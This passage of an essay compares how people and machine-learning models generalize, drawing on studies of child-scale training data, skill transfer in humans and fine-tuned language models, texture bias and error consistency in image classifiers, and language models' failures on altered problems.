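The gap is much wider on some rarer constructions. English speakers turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first "is" is a shortcut that works for short sentences like "the dog is hungry", so a learner that had only met those could just as well adopt it and produce "is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children somehow avoid this mistake, but networks trained on transcripts of conversations with children didn't reliably favor the main-clause rule. In another experiment, models barely beat guessing on questions, and raising the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

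The competition doesn't closely match a child's conditions, though. Models may read the text ten times, and the first two rounds set no limit on rereading. The rules don't limit computation either, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). On the other hand, the standard tracks provide only text, so models never see the things they read about. The text also isn't very similar to what children hear, and one of the 2025 winners trained on no speech addressed to children. Bazin and colleagues found no consistent effect of replacing such speech with Wikipedia, and take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently. It could also mean that the grammar test is too easy to show an effect.

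Results for vision are more favorable. Aw and colleagues trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, or about three months of waking time. The network is given one full frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and it predicts the missing parts. To do this well, it has to take the objects' appearance from the first frame and their movement from the visible patches of the second. Aw and colleagues can then find an object in a picture by shifting one small patch and checking what else moves with it in the network's prediction.

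Without any labels or training on the tests, the network was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points is farther away. It found objects about as well as several systems that had learned from human labels, though not as well as the best one. It was also close to perfect on most of a short physics test, which included tasks such as predicting what happens when a hand pushes one object into another. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, about two weeks of waking time, did nearly as well on most tasks. V-JEPA2, a different kind of network, did well on the physics test after ordinary large-scale training but not when trained only on the children's video, so the training method matters as well as the data.

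Aw and colleagues compared the network with other machines rather than with people, who they assumed would get nearly everything right. They also didn't test it for object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Even so, the result weakens the case that basic knowledge of objects has to be innate, since a suitably designed network learned a fair amount of it from a few weeks or months of experience. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes a model trained from scratch on both infants' video and the speech they heard. Its developers then trained it further on the kinds of task in the test, which makes it harder to compare with a child.

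### Mathematics and coding

Sutskever told Patel that evolution may have given people a very strong prior for vision, hearing and movement. The remaining argument that people generalize better comes from mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

Video games are a problem for this argument. They are even newer than mathematics, and people pick them up fast, but players took eleven times as long when Dubey and colleagues hid the cues that an old prior could use. People can therefore learn a new activity quickly by drawing on old abilities, not only by being better learners. The same may be true of mathematics and coding, which both use language, a sense of quantity, planning and an understanding of cause and effect.

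They also come after years of school. Four hours of mathematics a week, 40 weeks a year for 12 years, is 1,920 hours. Someone who learns to program quickly at 18 has already had that schooling, and so had the talented student in Sutskever's analogy.

But schooling doesn't explain how people learn so much from so few lessons. At the rate Patel uses, about 2,000 words an hour, those lessons contain under 4 million words, and a large language model has read vastly more mathematics than that. Patel grants that models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, but asks whether they are better at learning. Patel adds in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that an educated person, unlike a pretrained model, doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. A prior from evolution or school explains why the person starts ahead, but it doesn't easily explain why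 a model that has read so much still needs so many more examples to learn the next skill.

Byrnes argues that if earlier experience explained the whole human advantage, someone could train a known general-purpose algorithm on 18 years' worth of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in about 30 hours. Byrnes says no existing algorithm can do this, since somebody would have done it by now if one could. Knoche replies that such a system would need more computing power than a car can carry, but agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, especially for learning a model of the world that transfers to new tasks.

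## Do people and models carry skills from one domain to another?

Byrnes and Knoche both think that machines still lack a way of learning that transfers well to new tasks. But psychologists have been testing human transfer for over a century, and they have found people much worse at it than Sutskever's description suggests.

### The fortress and the tumor

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumor. A strong ray would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only 4 of 50 students (8%) found it without help.

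Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general sends a small group down each road, and they all arrive at once. Of the students told to try using this story, 76% came up with all or part of the ray solution.

In a further experiment, 27 students memorized the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what looked like a memory test, then tried the tumor puzzle. Twelve of them also read a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 (92%) solved the puzzle. Only 3 of the 15 students without the hint (20%) solved it, and two of those three hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, so most students without the hint had the knowledge they needed but didn't notice that it was relevant. Bauernschmidt,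 in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, later found the same benefit from a hint.

Students did better when the fortress story was the only one they memorized, but only 41% of them solved the puzzle without a hint. The experiments were small and used a single puzzle. Gick and Holyoak suggest that memorizing a story's wording may have kept students from thinking about its general idea.

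### Chess, music and memory training

Noticing an analogy is only one way to transfer a skill. Practice might also strengthen abilities that many tasks share, which is a common argument for teaching children chess or music. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined earlier reviews of such programs, covering almost 22,000 participants. Apart from a small correction, they measured each effect as:

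g = (trained group's average gain − comparison group's average gain) ÷ standard deviation of scores before training

A g of 0.30 would move an average person to about the 62nd percentile. Working memory, which several of the programs train, is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

| Training, and what the tests measured | All studies | Comparison group also did something demanding | Also corrected for unpublished results |
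|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, on other memory tasks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory, on reasoning, language and so on | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Music, on other cognitive and school tests | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess, on other cognitive and school tests | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Training slightly improves performance on similar tasks (near transfer). Sala and Gobet reviewed 41 studies in *Working memory training in typically developing children* and found that gains on memory tasks were larger the more the test resembled the training. Gains on dissimilar tasks (far transfer) nearly disappear when the comparison group also does something demanding, which suggests that people in the other studies improved partly because they expected to. The chess result is the least certain because only three studies had such a comparison group.

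*Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average, but that the measured benefits of teaching chess or music are smaller in better experiments. The correlation is probably due to intelligent people being more likely to excel at chess and music, rather than to training making people more intelligent.

Sala and colleagues conclude that a lack of far transfer is a constant of human cognition. This conclusion seems too strong, since it rests on studies of programs that mostly last weeks or months. They themselves note that years of schooling have a modest but fairly consistent effect on cognitive test scores.

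### Why people still learn new jobs quickly

A new hotel receptionist can be useful within days because they can already read a manual, follow a colleague's explanation, ask about whatever is unclear and check a bill that looks wrong. Using these skills, which they learned elsewhere, is transfer, and it is fairly far transfer if their previous job was very different, such as driving a bus.

A training experiment can't detect how much children's existing knowledge helps them learn something new, because the comparison group has the same abilities. If language and schooling help both groups equally, their contribution cancels out when we subtract one group's gain from the other's. The value of g therefore measures only what some weeks of chess add to everything a child already knows.

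The tumor puzzle shows how useful one of these abilities, following instructions, can be. The hint was a single sentence that didn't say which story to use or how to use it. But language models can follow instructions too, so we can't tell from how quickly people learn in everyday life whether they transfer skills better than models do.

### Training a model on mathematics alone

Researchers can test transfer more cleanly in models than in people, because they can train copies of the same model differently and compare them. They mostly use two training methods. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for each correct final answer, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce worked solutions token by token.

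*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over to unfamiliar rules and changed visuals, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning struggled. This is near transfer, since the task stayed the same.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone and tested it on other subjects. Qwen3-14B is a fairly small open model from Alibaba.

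| Test (% correct) | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The paper's transfer index is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the index was about 80% on other reasoning tests. Most of that comes from a planning test, where the starting score was so low that the relative gain was huge. A rough recalculation without that test gives about 15%.

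Later work shows that fine-tuning can produce much more transfer than this. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same base model on about 20,000 mathematical solutions with long written reasoning. They also saw little transfer after one pass through the data. With more passes, performance on other subjects often got worse and then recovered, and after eight passes the programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. Weaker models gained little or got worse. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests.

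The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning typically uses many attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning often uses one solution. When they gave fine-tuning as many solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, it transferred about as well. It did even better when 90% of the solutions came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model, so the best version of fine-tuning still required reinforcement learning first.

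### Is the model learning anything new?

Some of this transfer may only be a model learning how to take a test. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the original model scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where guessing among ten options would score about 10%. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it scored 45.7%. The model probably already knew many of the answers and learned to state them in a form the scoring program could read, since mathematics can't have taught it that much law and biology. The average over twelve general tests rose by 10 points, and about 8 of those points came from MMLU-Pro and two other tests with very low starting scores.

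In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 on the same mathematics problems. On many other tasks, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions. One possible reason is that the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from learning how to answer.

Cheng and colleagues' own explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that:

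chance of picking a workable strategy after training = original share of strategies that survive training and work on the new task ÷ original share of strategies that survive training

Suppose a model looks for a pattern 50% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and tries every case 20% of the time, and training eliminates trying every case. On a new task where only looking for a pattern works, the chance of choosing a method that works rises from 50% to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. If either algebra or trying every case works, but looking for a pattern doesn't, it falls from 50% to 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5%. If only trying every case works, it falls from 20% to zero.

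Their data partly fit this. Across 240 questions, Qwen averaged 3.24 strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Training may have introduced those strategies or made rare ones more common.

### Facts in the input and facts in the parameters

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same information. They used invented facts that pretraining couldn't have covered, then asked questions that required an inference. For example, a model that has learned that one made-up animal is bigger than another should be able to infer that the second is smaller.

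Models generally drew such inferences more flexibly from facts in their input than from facts learned through fine-tuning. But fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation that belonged to a larger body of connected facts. Fine-tuning worked better when Lampinen and colleagues had a model spell out inferences from the facts in its input and added those inferences to the training data.

So a model can be capable of an inference and still fail to make it from a fact stored in its parameters. This is a little like the students who had memorized the fortress story but didn't use it until they got a hint. The students' task was much harder, though, because they had to connect a military story with a medical puzzle. Few people who learn that Anna is taller than Ben need a hint to see that Ben is shorter. People can also use what a colleague explained a week ago, whereas a model loses what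 it learned in context once the text is no longer in its input, unless something saves it.

### Buying one skill at a time

Patel's best evidence for weak transfer in models is that AI companies buy expert data skill by skill. If learning to draft contracts made a model much better at writing market research, a company probably wouldn't need hundreds of consultants to demonstrate the research as well.

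But *The data black hole at the center of AI* also contains the best reply, which is that a company can spread the cost of the data over billions of sessions. Suppose that transfer alone would let a model do a task correctly 90% of the time, and customers want 99%. If the data for the extra nine points costs $20 million and people use the skill two billion times, the data costs one cent per use. A company would buy the data even if the model transferred skills very well. Employers similarly train experienced nurses to use new machines.

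The purchases therefore show that transfer alone doesn't make models as reliable as customers want, but not how large the shortfall is. The amount of data companies buy is better evidence of the size of that shortfall than the fact that they buy it, since a learner that needed only a few examples of each new skill wouldn't need hundreds of experts. Even so, most of the data may be needed for the last few percentage points of reliability.

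A more informative test would leave one skill out of training and measure how much training on the others improves it. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports a similar experiment with six domains. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science after reinforcement learning in other domains, but improving at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables took training data from those domains. The first three are also heavily covered in pretraining, so Patel may be right about skills that are rare in the pretraining data and wrong about common ones.

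### Comparing like with like

People and models both show near transfer. Working-memory training helps people a little on other memory tasks. In models the effect can be large. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a model on programming solutions, its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 14.7% to 60.3%. Fine-tuning on mathematical solutions instead raised it to 66.0%. Programming and mathematics are also arguably further apart than two memory tasks.

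For far transfer, the closest equivalent to teaching a child chess is another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned the model on solutions to Countdown, a simple number game. Its programming score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% and its graduate-level science score from 44.1% to 53.0%, though it got slightly worse at following instructions. Chess lessons barely raise children's other test scores, so taken at face value, these results favor the model.

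The comparison isn't fair, however. The model started with little practice at answering questions, so it had room for easy gains that a schoolchild doesn't have. The Countdown solutions also showed explicitly how to check a result and back out of a dead end, which chess lessons may never do. Models also get far more practice. Each of Cheng and colleagues' training runs involved about 1.6 million attempted solutions.

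None of these experiments taught people and models the same first skill, then tested both on the same second skill. A direct comparison would need newly invented tasks, because the fortress story and the tumor problem are almost certainly in the models' training data.

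## Do image classifiers still rely on shortcuts that people ignore?

Researchers have compared people and networks more directly on image recognition than on transfer, because they can give both the same altered pictures and the same list of labels to choose from.

### Texture and shape

An image network can learn a shortcut from ordinary photographs. Fur looks much the same in any small patch of a picture, so a network that detects cat fur can label most cats correctly without locating the ears and legs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks do this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by making pictures in which texture and shape indicate different objects.

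The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. They then used a technique called style transfer to redraw objects with the textures of others, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. This produced 1,280 pictures across 16 categories. All four networks in the study had recognized the original objects and textures, so they were able to classify by either one. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and clicked on a category, without being told to go by shape or texture.

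Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, out of all that name either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17% and 43% for the other three networks. People told to ignore the shape and name the texture still often named the shape.

The likely reason is that texture is enough for most of ImageNet. One network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, against 93% for ResNet-50. Training puts little pressure on a network to learn shape when texture already gives the right answer, as grass did for the cow classifier. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet, giving each picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly keeps the shapes but makes texture useless as a clue. After training on these pictures, the patch network scored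 only 10% on them, while ResNet-50 scored 79% and its shape bias rose to 81%. ResNet-50 also did better on most kinds of distortion, none of which it had trained on, though it did worse on blur. Its design hadn't changed, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures.

The test has two problems. A cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label, so a network that answers "elephant" hasn't clearly made a mistake. The pictures may also favor texture, because it fills the background as well as the object. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50 chose texture less often as the background got closer to plain white. Black silhouettes are a fairer test because they have a correct label. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) report that people got 75% of them right and networks averaged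 54%. So the shortcut was real, but the 22% figure probably exaggerates it.

### Seventeen ways to alter a picture

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) turned this kind of test into a benchmark called model-vs-human, with 17 sets of altered pictures. There is one set each of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, repainted pictures and the texture-shape conflicts, and the other twelve apply distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers in a darkened room. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to stop the brain from processing it further. This was done because most image networks process a picture in a single pass.

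The best of the 52 networks beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, texture-shape conflicts and blur, most of which have little useful texture. Averaged over all the sets, ResNet-50 got 56% right and people about 72%, while a network called Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, got 83%. The size of the training set mattered more than the design of the network. These results measure what people can recognize at a glance, and they might have done better with more time.

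### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on completely different pictures. Error consistency measures whether they fail on the same pictures more often than chance predicts. Suppose a person labels a share p of the pictures correctly and a network a share q. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share on which both are right or both are wrong should be:

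expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Error consistency compares this with the agreement that actually occurs:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the person gets 80 of 100 pictures right and the network gets 70. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If both fail on the same 12 pictures, both are right on 62, so they agree on 74 and the error consistency is (0.74 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.32. If they share only 6 failures, they agree on 62 pictures and the error consistency is zero.

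Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that agreement on the texture-shape conflicts averaged 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. Agreement between networks was much higher. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, which suggests that the two had learned similar rules despite their different designs.

Shared training data may explain this. In the 2021 tests, Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with an older network of a different design, also trained on ImageNet. The two scored 0.74 on sketches, while ResNet-50 scored only 0.44 with a second ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures. The difference was larger on repainted test pictures, 0.56 against 0.09. We would expect this if networks learn whatever shortcuts their training pictures contain.

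More accurate networks didn't always make mistakes more like people's. Across all 17 sets, Noisy Student's error consistency with people was 0.17, lower than ResNet-50's 0.21. But this comparison is slightly biased against Noisy Student, because a network that makes few mistakes can't share many of a person's. If a network gets 99% of a set right and a person gets 80%, their error consistency can't exceed 0.08.

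A fairer comparison uses networks about as accurate as people. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million web pictures with their captions, got 71% right and scored 0.28 for how closely its mistakes matched people's. ViT-L, trained only on ImageNet, was equally accurate and scored 0.22. Two people score about 0.43 with each other (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*). So networks still make different mistakes from people when accuracy is equal, though the difference is noticeably smaller for CLIP.

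How closely a network's mistakes match people's also depends on how hard the pictures are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, regrouped the benchmark's distortions by how much each one lowered people's accuracy, leaving out those that reduced people to guessing. They compared convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which build up a picture from small neighboring patches, with vision transformers such as ViT-L, which can relate distant parts of a picture from the start. The convolutional networks' mistakes were more like people's under moderate distortion, but the transformers' were more like people's under severe distortion. With heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Networks trained on pictures with text, like CLIP, matched people's mistakes well at both levels, but no network agreed with people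 as well as people agreed with each other. The study uses the same people's answers as the 2021 result, so it doesn't independently confirm that result.

### How much of the difference is in the eye?

Some of these differences may have nothing to do with learning. For a while, the network with the most human-like mistakes was Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers had adapted to label pictures. The researchers suspected that learning to generate pictures had made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They then removed detail from the pictures they gave to OpenCLIP, an open network of the same type as CLIP, without retraining it.

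| | Accuracy on altered pictures | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 96% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 71% | 99% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP | 78% | 60% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 75% | 91% | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 72% | 96% | 0.37 |

Wolff and colleagues chose the amount of blur that worked best on this benchmark, which could have inflated the result. But a filter based on 1979 measurements of human vision did almost as well, at 0.365. In a fifth of a second, the eye and the first stages of visual processing lose much of a picture's fine detail, so the people in these experiments probably lacked some of the information the networks used.

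Relying on fine texture is a shortcut only if it fails when conditions change, and OpenCLIP was more accurate on altered pictures with the fine detail than without it. Some of what looked like a shortcut was therefore good use of evidence that people couldn't see, so a low shape bias doesn't by itself show that a model relies on shortcuts.

The way a network learns still seems to matter. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained 11 versions of one network and changed only the balance between two goals. Discriminative training rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability, and generative training rewards it for giving real pictures a high probability. Apart from a correction that puts the two parts on the same scale, the quantity they maximized was:

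α × log p(picture) + (1 − α) × log p(label, given the picture)

They compared each version with people on six measures, including how glossy a surface looks, which parts of a picture matter for recognizing it, and error consistency on distorted pictures. A mixture always matched people best, with α between about 0.3 and 0.8. The best mixtures reached a shape bias of almost 0.7. One explanation is that a patch of fur may be enough for a network to choose a label, but judging whether a whole picture is realistic requires detecting whether its parts fit together.

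Adding some generative training improved on purely discriminative training with the same design and data. This result is more useful than the weaker labeling scores from purely generative training, which were expected because that version never learned what the labels mean. The mixtures' mistakes were still less like people's than Imagen's were, and Imagen was trained on far more data.

### Distortions that nobody has seen before

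Larger training sets make it harder to tell whether a network generalizes better or has already seen the kind of image it is tested on. The web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so a network trained on billions of web pictures may do well on blurred images because it saw many of them in training.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The other four cut it into bent vertical lines, hide it behind geometric shapes, shift strips of it sideways, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. In the laboratory, 19 people labeled 11,400 of these pictures. They had two and a half seconds to look at each one, rather than the glance allowed in the earlier benchmark, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

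Many of the networks did badly, but the best matched or beat the best people. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that people are simply more robust. It doesn't show that networks handle the changes people meet in daily life better, because the distortions were artificial and people chose among only 16 categories. But familiarity with the distortions is no longer a good explanation for the networks' success.

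### Adversarial examples

Networks remain much easier than people to fool on purpose. An attacker finds the tiny change that turns a picture into an adversarial example by using the same calculus as in training, but adjusts the pixels to increase the loss instead of adjusting the parameters to reduce it.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied the reverse case, in which a picture changes so much that people can't recognize it but the network still labels it correctly. Five people made 260 judgments of small pictures from ten categories. Their accuracy fell from 88% after slight changes to 8% after the largest ones, while the network stayed at 100%. The 8% comes from only 12 judgments, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 25%. The network scored 100% because the method searches for pictures that it gets right.

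A second network, which had no part in making the pictures, still labeled 48.5% of the most heavily changed ones correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The pictures therefore still contain some evidence that more than one network can use but people apparently can't.

Borji's experiment didn't test whether the usual tiny changes affect people, but Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They found that changes designed to fool several networks at once also influenced people who saw the pictures very briefly, though much less than they influenced networks. A change that reliably fools a network usually makes little difference to a person who has time to look properly.

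Resisting adversarial attacks doesn't make a network robust in general. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that included some trained on adversarial examples. Networks with more of this training had a higher shape bias but did worse on ordinary distortions. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

### More robust, or robust to different changes?

In picture-labeling tests, people and the best networks are robust to different changes. People resist tiny deliberate changes far better, and in 2021 they were also better at recognizing things from an outline or a blur. Networks do better with many kinds of noise, low contrast and odd coloring, at least when people get only a glance. These results would be hard to combine into a single ranking, because the ranking would depend on how many pictures of each kind the test contained.

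The claim that people are more robust is better supported for networks trained on less data. ResNet-50, trained on about 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, was clearly worse than people on altered pictures, while most of the networks that caught up were trained on between 14 million and 940 million. A supporter of Sutskever's view could reasonably say that people become robust with much less labeled data, but that argument is about how many examples a learner needs, which is the sample efficiency explanation that better generalization was supposed to replace.

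## Do language models fail when a familiar problem is changed?

Researchers can alter questions much as they alter pictures. If a model solves a problem about Anna's 12 apples but not the same problem about Omar's 17 pears, it has probably learned something narrower than arithmetic. Language models often failed tests like this in 2023 and 2024. The best ones now do much better, and on one recent test of easy questions, most of their remaining mistakes came from misreading pictures. People also get altered problems wrong, but researchers rarely give them exactly the same test as the models.

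### New numbers, new rules and longer puzzles

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 versions of each of 100 school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best at the time, lost less than a point. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores far more, by about 30 points for GPT-4o. In a problem about counting kiwis, models subtracted the five that were described as smaller than average. A small drop after the numbers change is hard to interpret because the new arithmetic may be harder, but subtracting the small kiwis is clearly a misunderstanding of the problem.

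Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, where each column carries at nine and 25 + 36 is 62. GPT-4 and other models usually beat chance but did much worse than under the ordinary rules. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, so the models' drop doesn't show a difference from people unless someone measures people's drop too.

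Some models still did worse on reworded questions in 2026. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. At least 13.8% of the original questions seem to have leaked into training data, so the models may have done better on the originals partly because they recognized them. But exact wording matters a lot in law and ethics, and some of the reworded questions may have been harder.

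The best-known dispute is about puzzles that get longer while their rules stay the same. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested models on several, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models that reason at length before answering solved the small stacks, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a sign of basic limits in how such models reason.

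However, we would also expect a collapse from a model that knows the method and occasionally slips. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and a single wrong move ruins the solution:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Alex Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the longest solutions didn't fit into the space models had for their answers. Some of the study's river-crossing puzzles also had no solution. In a small test, models wrote a short program that solves a tower of 15 disks. A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), partly supported both sides. Models solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travelers, but they still struggled with towers of around eight disks, a failure that lack of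 space can't fully explain.

The idea that language models have a basic limit on long reasoning looks much weaker now. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists, among AI's recent results, a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Such a proof needs a great many correct steps in a row. The paper focuses more on why the same models still get easy questions wrong.

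### Easy questions, asked many times

Humanity's First Exam, which Google published on November 24, 2026, has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

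Kelly and colleagues collected model mistakes that people had shared on social media and used them to work out which abilities to test. They then wrote new seed questions. Each seed had to look easy, need no expert knowledge, and make a wrong answer seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The five models were available in May and June 2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

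This last requirement is less strict than it sounds, because five models with four tries each have 20 chances to fail. A question that every model gets wrong only once in 50 tries would still have about a one-in-three chance of qualifying. But because the exam only includes questions that a model got wrong, it can't be used to estimate how often models fail at everyday questions.

The best five of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues' main score is stricter, since a model passes a group of four questions only if it answers each one correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%, and the weakest model got 18.6%.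 The models couldn't search the web or run code, which might have helped with some of the counting.

Both scores come from the same questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the fall from about 97% to 86%. Some of the fall follows from the scoring, because anyone who makes occasional mistakes will score lower when one wrong answer out of 16 counts as a failure. The strict score also combines failure to generalize to a changed question with unreliability, where a model gives different answers to an identical question.

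People did less well on the exam than its name suggests. According to Faisal, at least three out of four people answered each seed correctly, and their average on a single attempt was 90.8%. If that average covers just those seeds, with four people each, then on about 37% of the seeds one of the four answered incorrectly. The best models score above 90.8% on a single try, even though questions were kept only if some model had failed them and most people had passed them, and both criteria favored people. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since the models' scores include the variants and the human average doesn't.

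No human score is comparable to the 85.8%, because the 90.8% comes from single attempts at the seeds. If people's mistakes were completely random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain questions, so the true figure would be higher, but these data can't establish whether it would exceed 86%. People would also remember their earlier answers, whereas a model starts fresh on each try. A fair test would have to give people many new variants instead of repeats and keep them interested through hundreds of very easy questions.

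### Why does a model get one version wrong?

A model may answer wrongly about the neon sign because it has no general method for going through the words one at a time, because it has a method but sometimes loses its place, or because it sees a green letter as blue. Asking the same question repeatedly helps to tell occasional slips from fixed errors. Describing the colors to the model in words shows whether it can do the task when it doesn't have to see them.

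Most of the mistakes on Humanity's First Exam were of the last kind, with visual perception accounting for 73% of wrong answers. Of all wrong answers, 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% involved miscounting objects (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Since only 58% of the questions include a picture, models must have made mistakes on those at least about twice as often as on the rest. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, as we would expect if a model starts from a wrong impression of the picture. A network that names objects in distorted photographs as well as people do can still miscount the mugs in a clear photograph.

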